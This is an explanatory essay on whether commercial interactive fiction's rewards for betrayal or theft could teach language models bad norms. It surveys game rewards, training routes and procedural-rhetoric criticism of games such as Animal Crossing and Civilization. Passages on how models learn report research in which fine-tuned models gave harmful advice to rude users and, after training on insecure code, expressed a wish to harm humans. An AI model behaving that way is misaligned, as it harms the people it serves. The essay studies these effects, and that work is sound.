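# What Commercial Interactive Fiction Rewards, and Whether Language Models Learn Bad Norms From It

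## What the question is: games, their rewards, and the text that models learn from

Interactive fiction is storytelling in which the story depends on what the reader types or chooses. It began with the text adventures of the 1970s and now includes choice-based games and visual novels. Many of these works reward players with points, objects or a happier ending, and some give these rewards for theft or betrayal. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, which can include games and a good deal of what players write about them. Researchers also train models to play these games. The question is whether any of this makes a model more likely to behave badly outside games.

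### The games

Infocom's 1980 game *Zork I* is the usual example of a text adventure. The program describes a place (a field, a white house with a boarded front door), the player types a command such as "go north", and the program describes what happens next. The aim is to bring treasures out of an underground empire and put them in a trophy case. The game keeps a score out of 350 as a rough measure of progress and deducts points for setbacks (Gerrits, 2026, *Playing With AI*).

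Choice-based games replace typing with a list of options, and hypertext games have the player click on words in the story itself. IFComp, a yearly competition for interactive fiction, describes choice-based play as less about exploring a space than about keeping up momentum. The definition in the Interactive Fiction Technology Foundation (IFTF)'s *Frequently Asked Questions About Interactive Fiction* covers all of these games, since its only requirement is that the player deal mainly with text. People still broadly excluded choice-based games as recently as the early 2010s, according to The Living Glossary of Digital Narrative, a University of Bergen reference work. Machine-learning research leans towards this older meaning. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who issue text commands and receive score as the story advances, a description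 that fits *Zork I* much better than a choice-based romance with several endings.

A visual novel is a game told mainly through text and still images, in which choices lead to different storylines and endings. The player may read for twenty minutes before making a choice, such as which classmate to walk home with. *Japan's Contemporary Media Culture between Local and Global* traces the name to a series by the Japanese developer Leaf and treats intimate bonds with the characters as central to the experience. *What is a Visual Novel?*, a paper quoted in The Emu Café Social's *Visual Novel Definition From Academic Paper*, adds that the player must, at minimum, be able to affect the story world or how the story progresses.

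Gamified media are products that use features of games but are not games themselves, such as a language course that awards a badge for thirty days of practice. *Game reward systems* (Wang and Sun, 2011) discusses how these products can motivate people or change what they do in the physical world.

### What the games give

A game reward is anything a game gives for an act. The main kinds, with an example of each, are these:

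- **Points:** the score in *Zork I* rises when the player puts a treasure in the trophy case.
- **Items:** a guard hands over a key in exchange for a name.
- **Achievements:** a badge appears on the player's public profile for finishing without a single death.
- **Progress:** a gate opens and the next chapter begins.
- **Affection scores:** a visual novel adds one to a hidden number each time the player picks the reply a character likes.
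- **New scenes:** lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the case of a short film in which the player's character is at last reunited with their child.
- **A better ending:** a friend survives the last chapter only if the player was kind to her in the first.

Waszkiewicz, in *Game Studies*, finds that most research on reward systems concerns quests and achievements, neither of which is central to a typical visual novel.

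Reward bias is a game's tendency to reward wrong acts, leave them unpunished, or leave good acts unrewarded. The term comes from *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues counted such cases in twenty-five Infocom adventures. In one scene, the player earns a reward for gruesomely killing a lizard. Elsewhere, the player gets no reward for helping an old man and no penalty for blowing pepper in a butler's face.

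Players produce a lot of playthrough discourse, meaning what they write or say about playing: walkthroughs (step-by-step instructions for getting through a game), wikis, forum advice, reviews and commentary. The *Game Walkthrough Corpus (GWTC)* draws on 12,295 walkthroughs for about 6,000 games, but its public release contains only word counts because the walkthroughs are under copyright.

### How a language model learns

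Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict how documents in a very large corpus continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting stories well requires some grasp of the characters in them. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model completes the story with a small betrayal in which David writes a lukewarm reference. This is a good prediction of David's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the model has become any more like him, and much of the dispute about game text depends on that question.

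A persona is a character that a model can speak and act as. Pretraining leaves a model able to produce a great many of them. In post-training, which follows, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant with a chosen character, mostly by training it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusting it towards the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues describe the assistant as another persona, which post-training selects and refines, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

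Reinforcement learning is training that makes acts more likely when they earn a higher score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for problems with checkable answers, in which a correct answer earns a positive reward, a wrong one earns zero, and the training algorithm adjusts the model accordingly. "Reward" here means a number that the algorithm uses. A game's rewards, such as a new scene or a better ending, may matter a great deal to a player, but they become rewards in this sense only if a programmer turns them into numbers for the algorithm.

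A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, measured as a rate, so a single nasty reply is little evidence of one. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, measured how often GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice after further training on 6,000 short stories. In 100 of the stories, a helpful human character gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the training stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The stories had no choices or points, so the findings apply to games only by analogy.

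Training a model on narrow bad examples sometimes produces broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm humans.

### Three routes from a game to a model

A game can reach a model by reading, by imitation or by score.

On the reading route, the model is trained on the game's text or on writing about playthroughs. For famous games, the evidence that this happens is informal but hard to dismiss. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), ChatGPT offered a walkthrough of *Zork I* on request, and the researchers supposed that it had read a lot about the game. Gerrits watched a Claude model enter the game's maze and remark that the maze had a specific solution. The model might have been recalling a walkthrough, but Gerrits points out that the remark might also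 be empty, since every maze has a specific solution.

In the imitation approach, developers train a model to do what recorded players did. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used 426 transcripts of people playing text games together to train GPT-2, an early language model, to produce the player's next command. The largest recent effort, *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), used 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, but its model turns images into gamepad presses and handles no language. The researchers also discarded stretches in which the player pressed something less than half the time, which would remove most of a visual novel.

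When a model learns from a game's score, it plays the game and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns points. Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho, software that gives a learning program the scores of text adventures, including commercial Infocom titles, as its reward. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used four Jericho games, including *Zork I*, to train a small language model. A second network learned from the points to estimate how good each command was, and those estimates determined which of the language model's choices the training reinforced.

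Newer commercial games seldom offer such a convenient number. *Player-1* (2026) notes that programming rewards for many different commercial games is hard to scale. Its model starts from 6,044 recorded stretches of play and then learns from feedback on its own. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by rebuilding tasks from the crime game *Grand Theft Auto V* and rewarding a model for completing them. They used reinforcement learning only on tasks that involved walking from place to place, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what the original game rewards.

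Developers often combine routes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models first on correct solutions to computer-generated text games and then on the games' built-in reward. Yao and colleagues trained only a separate network on the score, so that the language model would not overfit to one game. Any bad lesson in the score would have been learned by that network instead of the language model.

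### One betrayal by all three routes

An invented scene makes the differences easier to see. The player has reached a prison with the help of Wick, a smuggler, who is now hiding in the cellar. The warden has a key and wants to know where Wick is. The player types "tell warden about Wick", and the game prints:

> The guards drag Wick out from behind the barrels. He looks at you once and says nothing. The warden drops an iron key into your hand. Your score has gone up by 10 points.

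A walkthrough covers the same moment in one line:

> Tell warden about Wick (+10). Take the key, go north, unlock the grate.

And a player writes on a forum:

> It took me three tries to actually type it. Wick carried me through the whole first act. Is there really no other way to get that key?

On the reading route, a model learns to predict all of this text. The game's text could teach it that informers get paid, and also that the person they inform on looks at them in a certain way. The walkthrough leaves out that look and lists the betrayal as one more step, in the same tone as unlocking a grate. If a model picked up indifference from game writing, I would expect it to come more from the walkthrough than from the game's text. The forum comment could teach nearly the opposite, since it describes the same act along with a person's reluctance to do it. The ten points have no special force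 here, because the model is rewarded no more for predicting "+10" than for predicting "barrels".

A model trained by imitation can copy only the players' commands. If seventy of a hundred recorded players gave Wick up, a faithful imitator will give him up about seventy times in a hundred, whether the game awarded ten points or none. The commands don't record hesitation, because a player who agonised for an hour typed the same four words as one who didn't care. The model's input may also leave out earlier events. Yao and colleagues' model chose each command using the current description, the previous description and the command in between, so its input would not include anything Wick did in the first act.

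On the score route, the points affect training, and betraying Wick may be worth more than the ten points it earns immediately. Suppose the key opens the grate on the next move, for no points, and the player gets a treasure worth 20 on the move after that. Reinforcement learning usually counts later points for less; say each move of delay multiplies them by 0.9. Betraying Wick is then worth 10 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 20) = 26.2. Refusing is worth 0 if it leaves the grate shut and there is nothing else to win. If the designer removed the ten points, betrayal would still be worth 16.2, because it would still lead to the treasure. Wick's silence affects these totals only if it changes what the player can earn later.

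### Rewarding, endorsing, carrying over

People who worry about such scenes, and people who dismiss the worry, tend to slide between three claims.

One claim is that the game rewards the betrayal. This is a fact about the rules, which anyone can check by playing the game or reading its source code. Hendrycks and colleagues read the code, annotating more than 400,000 lines across the games they studied.

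Another is that the game endorses the betrayal, which is a claim about what the whole work means. Suppose the final chapter leads the player past the gallows where the warden has hanged Wick. The player still has the ten points, but it would be odd to say that the game approves of the betrayal. Yet the gallows don't settle the question if a game can also persuade through its rules and processes, as distinct from its words or images. Ian Bogost calls this kind of persuasion procedural rhetoric.

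The last is that someone who learns from the game, whether a person or a model, will behave similarly elsewhere. This is a prediction about the learner, and reading the source code or interpreting the ending cannot establish it. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably warn that agents may inherit biases from the games they train on, but their experiments measured how agents behaved inside the games.

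The last claim may depend on more than the act itself. Marks and colleagues report that training on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned when the user's prompt explicitly asks for that code. They attribute this to the code becoming evidence of following instructions rather than of malice. A walkthrough also answers a request, since its reader asked how to win, so "tell warden about Wick" may be harmless to learn from for the same reason. But their result is about code. Testing whether a game has the same effect would require training one model on the betrayal of Wick as a move in a game and another on the same betrayal without the game, then comparing how each treats people who trust it.

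## The view that a game's rules persuade

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, introduced the idea of procedural rhetoric. He and the critics who use his method write mostly about big commercial games such as *Animal Crossing* and *Civilization*. Neither is interactive fiction, so applying their findings to text adventures and visual novels is an extrapolation.

### Murray's procedures and Bogost's arguments

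*Procedural Rhetoric*, the first chapter of Bogost's 2007 book *Persuasive Games*, defines procedural rhetoric as "the practice of persuading through processes in general and computational processes in particular". A process is the way something works, such as how a shop handles returns. Bogost imagines a customer who first opens a new DVD player after the fourteen-day return period has passed and finds that it is broken. A clerk might listen and make an exception, but a website just compares two dates and rejects the return. The shop could have programmed an exception for frequent buyers, so the refusal reflects somebody's decision about how to treat customers, even if nobody put it into words.

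Bogost took the idea of the computer as a machine for following rules from Janet Murray's *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997). Murray describes digital works as procedural, participatory, spatial and encyclopedic, and by procedural she means the computer's "defining ability to execute a series of rules". An author in this medium writes both the text and the rules by which it appears. One of her examples is Eliza, a program from the mid-1960s that imitates a therapist. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, couldn't know what people would type, so he wrote rules for picking out their phrases and turning them into questions. Bogost considers the procedural property more important than the other three because he thinks executing rules is what separates computers from other media, and he adds that a set of rules can work as an argument.

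Bogost proposes that games persuade through the enthymeme, Aristotle's name for an argument with a step left out. "We cannot trust this man, as he is a politician" persuades only listeners who add that politicians are untrustworthy. In a game, Bogost argues, the player supplies the missing step by acting within limits set by the rules. King's *Procedural Rhetorics* illustrates the difference with *The McDonald's Videogame*, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria. An article can describe how beef gets from a field to a Happy Meal, but the game requires the player to slaughter the cow.

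The player of that game manages the pasture, the slaughterhouse, the restaurant and the head office, and must bribe a governor to get more land. The player can put diseased cows into the burgers and use lobbying to deal with health officers who object. Staying in business for long requires growth hormones and paid lobbying, which Bogost reads as an argument that fast food depends on corruption. The game would look terrible in a count of reward bias, yet Molleindustria made it to condemn the acts it rewards. The rules make corruption profitable, but the player has to gather from elsewhere, such as the drawings, the jokes and the name of the company, whether the game is meant to condemn corruption or recommend it.

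Bogost also cites *Freaky Flakes*, a program on a children's website, as a poor use of rules to make an argument. It lets the user design a cereal box and explains the tricks that advertisers use, such as choosing orange because it stimulates the appetite. Whatever the user picks, the program displays "Your box looks great!" Bogost would have preferred simulated children who buy some boxes and ignore others, so that the user could fail and work out why. His complaint applies to many choice-based stories. If every option leads to the same scene, the choice teaches the player nothing about how the story's world works.

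The theory fits some interactive fiction quite well. Bogost opens his book with *Tenure*, a 1975 simulation of a teacher's first year, played mainly by answering multiple-choice questions. In one of his playthroughs, a good student called Jack keeps arriving late because the maths teacher keeps the class past the bell. Confronting the maths teacher may start gossip in the staff lounge, and telling Jack to sort it out may lower Jack's opinion of the player. The answers add up and change how the principal, the other teachers and the students feel about the player, which is close to how affection scores work in a visual novel.

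But in a visual novel with twenty minutes of reading between choices, the rules play a much smaller part. Bogost uses the designer Chris Crawford's term "process intensity" for how much a program relies on processes rather than stored data, and a story like that is nearly all stored data. Most of whatever it teaches would have to come from the writing.

### What a player may do and what a player must do

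Four years before Bogost's book, another game designer, Gonzalo Frasca, made a similar case in *Simulation versus Narrative* (2003). He considers how to portray a workers' strike. Zola's novel *Germinal* ends in defeat and Ken Loach's film *Bread and Roses* in victory, and each author had to choose one outcome. Frasca imagines a strategy game in which the player organises the strike and can replay it as often as they like. A designer who makes that game extremely hard to win expresses a belief about how likely social change is without having to state it.

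Frasca calls this simulation rhetoric, and he finds four places where a designer's ideology can enter:

- **Representation** is how people and places look. New character designs could turn the shooting game *Quake* into a fight between Israelis and Palestinians while every rule stayed the same.
- **Manipulation rules** determine what the player can do.
- **Goal rules** determine what the player must do to win.
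- **Meta-rules** determine how far players may change the game itself, for instance with an editing tool.

Frasca's hardest example is *Grand Theft Auto III*, in which the player can shoot a prostitute after sex and take money from her. Many people found this disgusting. Frasca points out that players don't have to do it to win, and he thinks allowing them to kill sex workers conveys a very different message from requiring it.

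That seems right, but it makes optional rewards hard to classify. Frasca counts the bonus fruit in *Ms. Pac-Man* as a manipulation rule, like the rule for how a pawn moves. But he gives rewards more weight when he discusses *The Sims*, a game about running a household. The game permits same-sex relationships, which he takes as a sign of tolerance, and he says it would have to reward them before anyone could accuse it of promoting them. By that standard, *Grand Theft Auto III* does more than permit the acts it rewards with money. Much of the dispute about game rewards concerns optional acts like these.

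### The mortgage in *Animal Crossing*

The best-known reading of this kind concerns a gentle game about village life. In *Animal Crossing* (2002), the player moves to a village of talking animals and spends the days fishing, gardening and decorating a house. Bogost (2008), in *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, finds a model of consumer debt in it, which he builds up from the rules:

1. The player arrives with no money. Tom Nook, a raccoon who runs the shop and sells the houses, provides a shack, a mortgage and some chores.
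2. Fish, insects, fossils and errands bring in money, which the player can spend on furniture or put towards the mortgage.
3. When the player has paid off the mortgage, Nook offers a bigger house with a bigger mortgage. The player can decline, but he makes the offer again at every visit.
4. A bigger house has room for more things. Buying them fills it up, and the next extension starts to look attractive.
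5. After a major payment, Nook closes his shop and reopens it with more to sell. It begins as a wooden shack and ends as a two-storey department store.
6. The animal neighbours stay in their small houses, never appear in Nook's shop, and doze on their porches at twilight.

Bogost concludes that debt and acquisition each lead to more of the other, and that the borrower's payments make the lender rich. The amounts are large enough for a player to feel this. The last mortgage is more than 700,000 bells (the game's currency). An ordinary catch sells for 300 to 1,000 bells, so paying off the mortgage takes at least 700 of them.

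Anyone can confirm by playing that Nook's shop grows and that the neighbours' houses don't, but no rule makes a player want more furniture. Bogost's five-year-old son wanted furniture and a house as big as his father's, so he completed the cycle himself. This is a good example of an enthymeme, but it also shows how fragile one can be, because a player who is happy in the shack never reaches the argument.

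### How to read another game this way

The same method works on other games. Suppose that in an invented visual novel the player is courting a florist named Mina.

1. **List the acts that the game allows.** The player can choose replies, buy presents, and reload an earlier save after saying the wrong thing.
2. **List the acts that it rewards, with the amounts.** Agreeing with Mina adds 1 to a hidden affection score, a present adds 3, and an argument takes away 2. At 20 she declares her love and the happy ending begins, so seven presents are enough.
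3. **List the acts that are missing.** The player can't disagree with Mina and rise in her esteem. Mina can't turn down somebody who has reached 20.
4. **Say what the world would be like if it worked this way.** Love would be something that a person owes to whoever has given them enough presents.

A critic can test a claim about a game's rules by changing one rule and checking whether the claim still holds. This one would fail if Mina could refuse at 20, but not if she sold books instead of flowers. If a claim holds however the rules are changed, the critic probably got it from the script.

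Mina's game is only an illustration, so it can't show how real dating games treat affection. The scholarly readings here deal mainly with money and territory. Frasca discusses whom a character may love in *The Sims*, but not whether presents can win that love.

The list of missing acts is the easiest to misuse, because every game leaves out nearly everything. King quotes Bogost's view that rules model a chosen part of a system to draw attention to it. Leaving income tax out of a football game, for example, makes no claim about income tax. An absence matters more when players have a reason to try the missing act. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a professor of computational media, gives an example in a UC Santa Cruz interview, *Ahead of new game release, Animal Crossing*. While playing *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* (2020), his children noticed that the most interesting characters owned businesses. They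 tried to start their own, but the game had no way of recognising what they were doing.

The method can also reveal an argument the designers didn't intend. King helped develop *Rhetorical Peaks*, a teaching game meant to make students think about credibility. In it, the player had to gain the trust of a raven in a damaged wood by wearing an environmentally friendly outfit. King later saw that the rules reduced credibility to wearing the right clothes, and he remarked that some ravens might trust you less for faking it.

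### Public spending in *Civilization III*

*Civilization* is a series of strategy games in which the player leads a people from 4000 BCE into the future. *In Defense of Procedurality*, Hawreliak's essay for the online publication First Person Scholar, discusses the roads in *Civilization III*, whereas critics usually write about the series' wars.

Roads and railways let the player trade and bring in luxuries. Trade makes the citizens happier and more productive, and railways also help workers clean up pollution. If the player stops building, the economy collapses and then the civilisation does too, whether the player has chosen despotism, democracy, communism or fascism. Hawreliak sees in this the argument of Barack Obama's "You didn't build that" speech, in which Obama reminded business owners that they rely on publicly funded roads and schools. The player also needs banks and a stock exchange,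 so Hawreliak considers the game's economics fairly moderate. He also finds a point about gratitude in the timescale. The Pyramids can take 50 turns to build, or several hundred years of game time, and he compares such projects with highways, for which people rarely thank the government.

His essay is valuable because it shows that the method doesn't always lead to findings of greed or violence. But the list of missing acts weakens his conclusion. The player is in effect the state, so nobody else can decide to build a road, and the game offers no comparison between public and private roads. The rules therefore give much stronger support to the claim that infrastructure matters than to the claim that governments have to provide it. In a reply to Miguel Sicart, a critic of Bogost who had commented on the essay, Hawreliak accepted that he might be applying the theory too broadly.

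### Conquest

The more common reading of the series is much darker. As Chapman, who studies historical games, summarizes it, the player generally has to re-enact European expansion and subjugate other cultures to do well. Lammes, one of the scholars he cites, was writing about *Civilization III*, the same game in which Hawreliak found a case for public works. The two readings are compatible, since Hawreliak's concerns what players do inside their borders and the more common one concerns what they do beyond them.

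The most detailed version of this view is Ford's *eXplore, eXpand, eXploit, eXterminate*, which is about *Civilization V*. In Ford's view, the game lets any people become an empire but nothing else. He begins with the order in which players discover technologies. The Zulu, the Romans and the Koreans all share the same technology tree, in which chivalry is a prerequisite for particle physics. Whichever people they lead, players who want to win through science have to complete the Apollo Program and launch a spaceship. The land matters only for what it yields. A city beside a mountain can build an observatory that raises its science by 50 per cent, and a player who controls Uluru gets extra food and faith. "Barbarians" attack relentlessly but have no history and no aims, so the player has no reason to hesitate before wiping them out.

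There are objections to this. Current Affairs' *What is Civilization?* (2024) lists ways to win through science, culture, diplomacy and religion as well as war. Ford answers that these other victories still require exploration, which the game rewards largely because it leads to expansion. Ted Friedman, writing about *Civilization II*, found the violence easier to accept because it is so abstract. Any nation can be the coloniser, and the barbarians belong to no particular people. Ford thinks this makes the violence worse, because the barbarians' ethnicity is irrelevant only because the game treats them as unimportant. Chapman adds that such games usually leave out slavery and genocide and turn domination into pluses and minuses, so players see no suffering that might make them feel guilty. The blog Experience Points (2010) noticed that *Civilization V* also leaves out poverty and social classes.

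Chapman also offers a non-ideological explanation. In chess, as in many sports, occupying space gives a player power, and empire is an obvious historical theme for rules like that. *Civilization* may therefore reward expansion because expanding makes for a good contest, whatever the designers think about history. Bogost would still count the result as a claim, since he allows that games can make claims inadvertently. But Chapman's explanation means a critic can't infer the designers' opinions from what the game rewards.

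Players can also reverse history, for example by leading the Iroquois to conquer Europe, and Chapman cites a study in which this helped motivate indigenous students. He doesn't think such reversals are enough, because players still win by doing the same things.

### Opposite arguments from the same rules

*Animal Crossing* is a harder test, because critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the same cycle of work and growth. Bogost called the exchange of debt for space and goods a "vicious cycle". A reviewer of *New Horizons* for The Objective Standard (2020) called earning and reinvesting a "virtuous cycle". When the shop was paying double for wooden stakes, the reviewer made some from spare logs, sold them for 145,000 bells, paid off the mortgage and invested the rest. The reviewer praises the game for teaching children that healthy relationships depend on trade for mutual benefit.

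Wardrip-Fruin worried about the "neoliberal ideas" that the same game was bringing to children. He told UC Santa Cruz that the player does assigned piecework, much like a gig worker, and can never have a project of their own. In a talk that Boing Boing (2020) shared, Naomi Clark of New York University compares Nook to the leader of an eighteenth-century Japanese village who manages a communal debt. Bogost's reading had softened by then. In a review of *New Horizons* quoted by Boing Boing (2020), he describes a world "with no losers", where a player can fish for money, for the museum or just to watch the moon on the water, and none of these is more virtuous than another.

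These critics mostly agree about the rules: work brings money, money brings growth, and nobody goes bankrupt. They disagree about what to compare the game with. Readers who have an ideal village in mind will see a debt trap, but a comparison with the rental market may make the game look like a refuge. Vossen (2020), in *Tom Nook, Capitalist or Comrade?*, writes as someone with unstable housing and no job, and she finds Nook's loan strikingly kind because it carries no interest and nobody can take the house away.

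Playing the game could settle the factual part of the disagreement. The Objective Standard's reviewer says that players can eventually specialise in jobs they choose, whereas Wardrip-Fruin says that they can only do the tasks they are given. The wooden stakes suggest that both are partly right, because the player chose what to make but had no say in which items the shop paid double for.

So two critics can find opposite arguments in the same rules, at least when the argument includes a verdict. The method is fairly reliable at describing how a game's world works, but much less so at judging whether that world is good. Vossen collects tweets, memes and comics in which players argue over whether Nook is a villain or a benefactor. A reader of such playthrough discourse would pick up explicit judgements, on both sides, that the rules leave open.

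### Whether anyone is persuaded

Bogost uses "persuasion" in two senses. In the classical sense, it means changing someone's opinion or actions. In the modern sense, it can mean expressing an idea effectively, which a game can do even if every player rejects it. Much of his theory depends only on the modern sense.

Bogost is clearest about this when he discusses his own work. In 2004 the Illinois House Republicans commissioned him to make *Take Back Illinois*, a game about their policies. To win the part about medical malpractice, a player must lower the maximum that courts may award for non-economic damages. Bogost says players come away understanding the party's position, not "brainwashed", and can then accept or reject it. Similarly, he says players of *Animal Crossing* might embrace consumer capitalism or begin to question it. His view is sensible, but because it fits both outcomes, it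 can't predict which one will happen.

At other times Bogost and his publisher make a stronger claim. King quotes a passage from *Persuasive Games* in which players incorporate a game's claims into their lives and carry them into future experiences. Penguin Random House's page for the book says that video games "mount arguments and influence players". Bogost's best support for the stronger claim is about vividness. The rhetorician Charles Hill ranked kinds of information from statistics, the least vivid, to actual experience, the most vivid, and suggested that vivid information seems to persuade better. *Procedural Rhetoric* places works with rich, meaningful processes, including interactive fiction, just below actual experience and above film. This placement is plausible, but Bogost bases it on reasoning about the medium and does not compare what players believed before and after a game.

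There is little evidence about real players. *Is Tom Nook a capitalist?* quotes Bogost's later remark that *Animal Crossing* taught his son about "the trap of long-term debt" before the boy had a bank account. This is only one child, whose father studies games for a living, and people who understand long-term debt can still get into it.

*America's Army*, which the US Army released in 2002 to help with recruiting, reached far more people. A player who shoots the drill sergeant goes straight to a prison cell, and one who completes missions earns points that raise an Honor score. Bogost calls this system a convincing procedural rhetoric for the chain of command. More than 600,000 people finished the basic training within six months, but they had to obey to keep playing, so the figure doesn't show how many came to think more highly of obedience or of the Army.

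Some rewards affect players without making any claim about the world. The rewards in the online game *World of Warcraft* persuade people to keep playing, which Bogost calls "self-referential" persuasion. *Comments on "Ideological Frames"* (2008), a blog discussion of Bogost's book, questions whether this amounts to an argument. *New Horizons* has a similar reward: a machine on the island gives a bonus that grows with each daily visit and drops back to the minimum if the player misses a day. Wardrip-Fruin saw that, because of this bonus, his children had to log in at least once a day, whatever the family had planned. The bonus changed what they did every day without convincing them of anything about debt or capitalism.

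## The view that players decide what a game means

The rules of *Animal Crossing* don't settle whether Tom Nook is a villain, so players can argue about it. Miguel Sicart, a game scholar at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics who study a game through its rules have neglected the players, who settle such questions.

### Sicart's objection

In *Against Procedurality* (2011), Sicart uses the term proceduralism for the view that a game's meaning lies in its rules. As he describes it, the designer builds a message into the system, and the player only sets it going. He traces the idea to Bogost but also finds it among designers such as Brenda Brathwaite and John Sharp, who wrote that "the rules of the game are the game". He points out that if this were true, anyone who took a different meaning from a game would be playing it wrongly.

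Sicart borrows from Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who argued that amusement under capitalism had come to resemble work. He thinks a game with a lesson fixed in advance makes play resemble work too, because the player pursues a result that somebody else chose. He calls this instrumental play and accepts that many people enjoy chasing achievements. But he thinks play also includes expressing oneself and bending the rules with other people. Players bring their own values and politics to a game, and he argues that the game can raise ethical questions only if it gives them room to use those values.

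In the invented prison scene, one player informs on Wick, the smuggler, out of curiosity, and another does it because she has decided that her character is a coward. The rules give both players ten points, so a critic who reads only the source code will see the same act, but Sicart would want to know what each player was doing.

Much of Sicart's evidence is about designers. Rod Humble made *The Marriage*, a game that tries to represent marriage through rules alone, and then explained its meaning on his website. Jason Rohrer published a similar statement about *Passage*. Sicart asks why anyone would need these statements if the rules already contained the meaning. That is a fair objection to the idea that rules need no help from words. But many poets have also written notes to their own poems, and rules can express an argument even if it is obscure.

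Sicart also complains that proceduralists have little data about players. He offers no new data, though he cites T. L. Taylor's research on players who drop a designer's rules and adopt their own. He is mainly concerned with multiplayer games, which limits how far his essay applies to interactive fiction. Someone reading a visual novel alone has nobody to renegotiate the rules with. She can reload, refuse, stop reading or interpret a happy ending as sad, but she has much less freedom than the players Sicart has in mind.

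### What survives the reply

*Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, a published reply, argues that Sicart describes his opponents too narrowly. It places Chris Crawford and Noah Wardrip-Fruin at the core of proceduralism, and Sicart discusses neither. Sicart partly concedes this in an endnote, where he says he is criticising only the most popular version of the idea.

The reply also gives an example much older than Bogost's book. Robert Abelson's "Goldwater machine" simulated the opinions of Barry Goldwater, a candidate in the 1964 US presidential election, and could blame communists for any event the user entered. A cartoonist could make the same joke with a flow chart in which every arrow leads to "blame communists". The program's rules clearly express an opinion about Goldwater, even if the user disagrees with it.

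The reply's strongest objection is that two of Sicart's claims are in tension. He sometimes says that rules contain less meaning than proceduralists believe, but at other times he complains that certain games leave the player no part in making the meaning. That complaint could be true only if the designer had already put much of the meaning into the game. The reply's author concludes that Sicart really objects to preachy games, and notes that pamphlets and films can be just as preachy.

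Having choices also doesn't necessarily set players free. The reply quotes Sarah Roberts, who says of interactive art that "the artist has planned every option that can happen". This is almost literally true of choice-based fiction, where a player can spit in the warden's face only if a writer included that option.

Sicart oversimplifies Bogost's view, since Bogost accepts that players may reject a game's argument. But Sicart's final request is reasonable. He asks critics to pair each analysis of a game's rules with an analysis of how people play it, and the opposite readings of Nook's mortgage are a good reason to do so.

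### Goals that players put down again

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, explains how people can try hard to get something in a game and stop caring about it an hour later. Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, starts from Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The explanation has five steps:

1. The game sets a goal that has little value in itself, such as getting a ball through a hoop.
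2. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, such as using a ladder.
3. The player accepts the goal and the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible.
4. During play, the player treats winning as if it mattered for its own sake. Somebody who kept remembering that the struggle was the point might put off winning to make it last longer.
5. The game ends, and the player stops caring about the goal.

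Nguyen calls this kind of goal a disposable end. In his example, friends open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them wanted green tokens before the game. While they play, a plan to steal somebody's pile can make a player sweat, and afterwards they shove all the tokens into a bag.

Some players simply want to win, which Nguyen calls achievement play. In striving play, people take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. His example is his own racquetball games against his wife. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could sensibly refuse, because the games would become lopsided and less fun. Someone who cared mainly about winning would accept.

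This is a good reason to doubt that a player who betrays Wick has learned to value betrayal. She may have wanted the ten points the way people want green tokens. Whether a language model can stop pursuing a game's goals when the game ends is a separate question.

Nguyen's account covers only part of interactive fiction. He says that wholly narrative games such as *The Stanley Parable* seem to contain no obstacles, and he treats make-believe as a different form of play. *Zork I*, which is scored out of 350 points, fits his account well. A visual novel fits it when the player is working towards a particular ending, but much less well when she is absorbed in the story and cares about the characters.

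In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, Camp (2023) doubts that players keep a game's goals so separate from the rest of their lives. She thinks that complete absorption is fairly rary and that even skilled players keep thinking about their friends' feelings. She hates *Monopoly* partly because playing it shows that she is good at ruining other people and can even revel in it. She also mentions *Train*, a board game by Brenda Romero (formerly Brathwaite), in which players move yellow pieces efficiently along a track and then realise that they have been sending prisoners to concentration camps. The game is meant to make players feel complicit, which it could hardly do if they could disown everything they did during play.

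Camp argues, mostly from her own experience, that games give people ways of acting that they can also use elsewhere. A player could therefore get better at betrayal without becoming any keener on it, a possibility that is easy to miss.

### Scores that people take home

Nguyen is much more worried about scores outside games. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, says that value capture happens under three conditions:

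1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings present a simpler version of those values, often as a number.
3. They adopt the simple version as it stands, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

He tells of a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. His stronger evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools. Prospective students had often thought about which school suited their own aims, but once the rankings appeared, most seemed to care directly about getting into the "best" school on the list.

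Using a score isn't enough to count as value capture. Someone who counts her steps is still deciding for herself what she values if she checks after a few months whether she feels any better and is ready to stop if she doesn't. Value capture can also be hard to notice, and a survey of people's values could miss it. Nguyen describes an academic who still says he cares about truth but judges each of his articles by how often others cite it.

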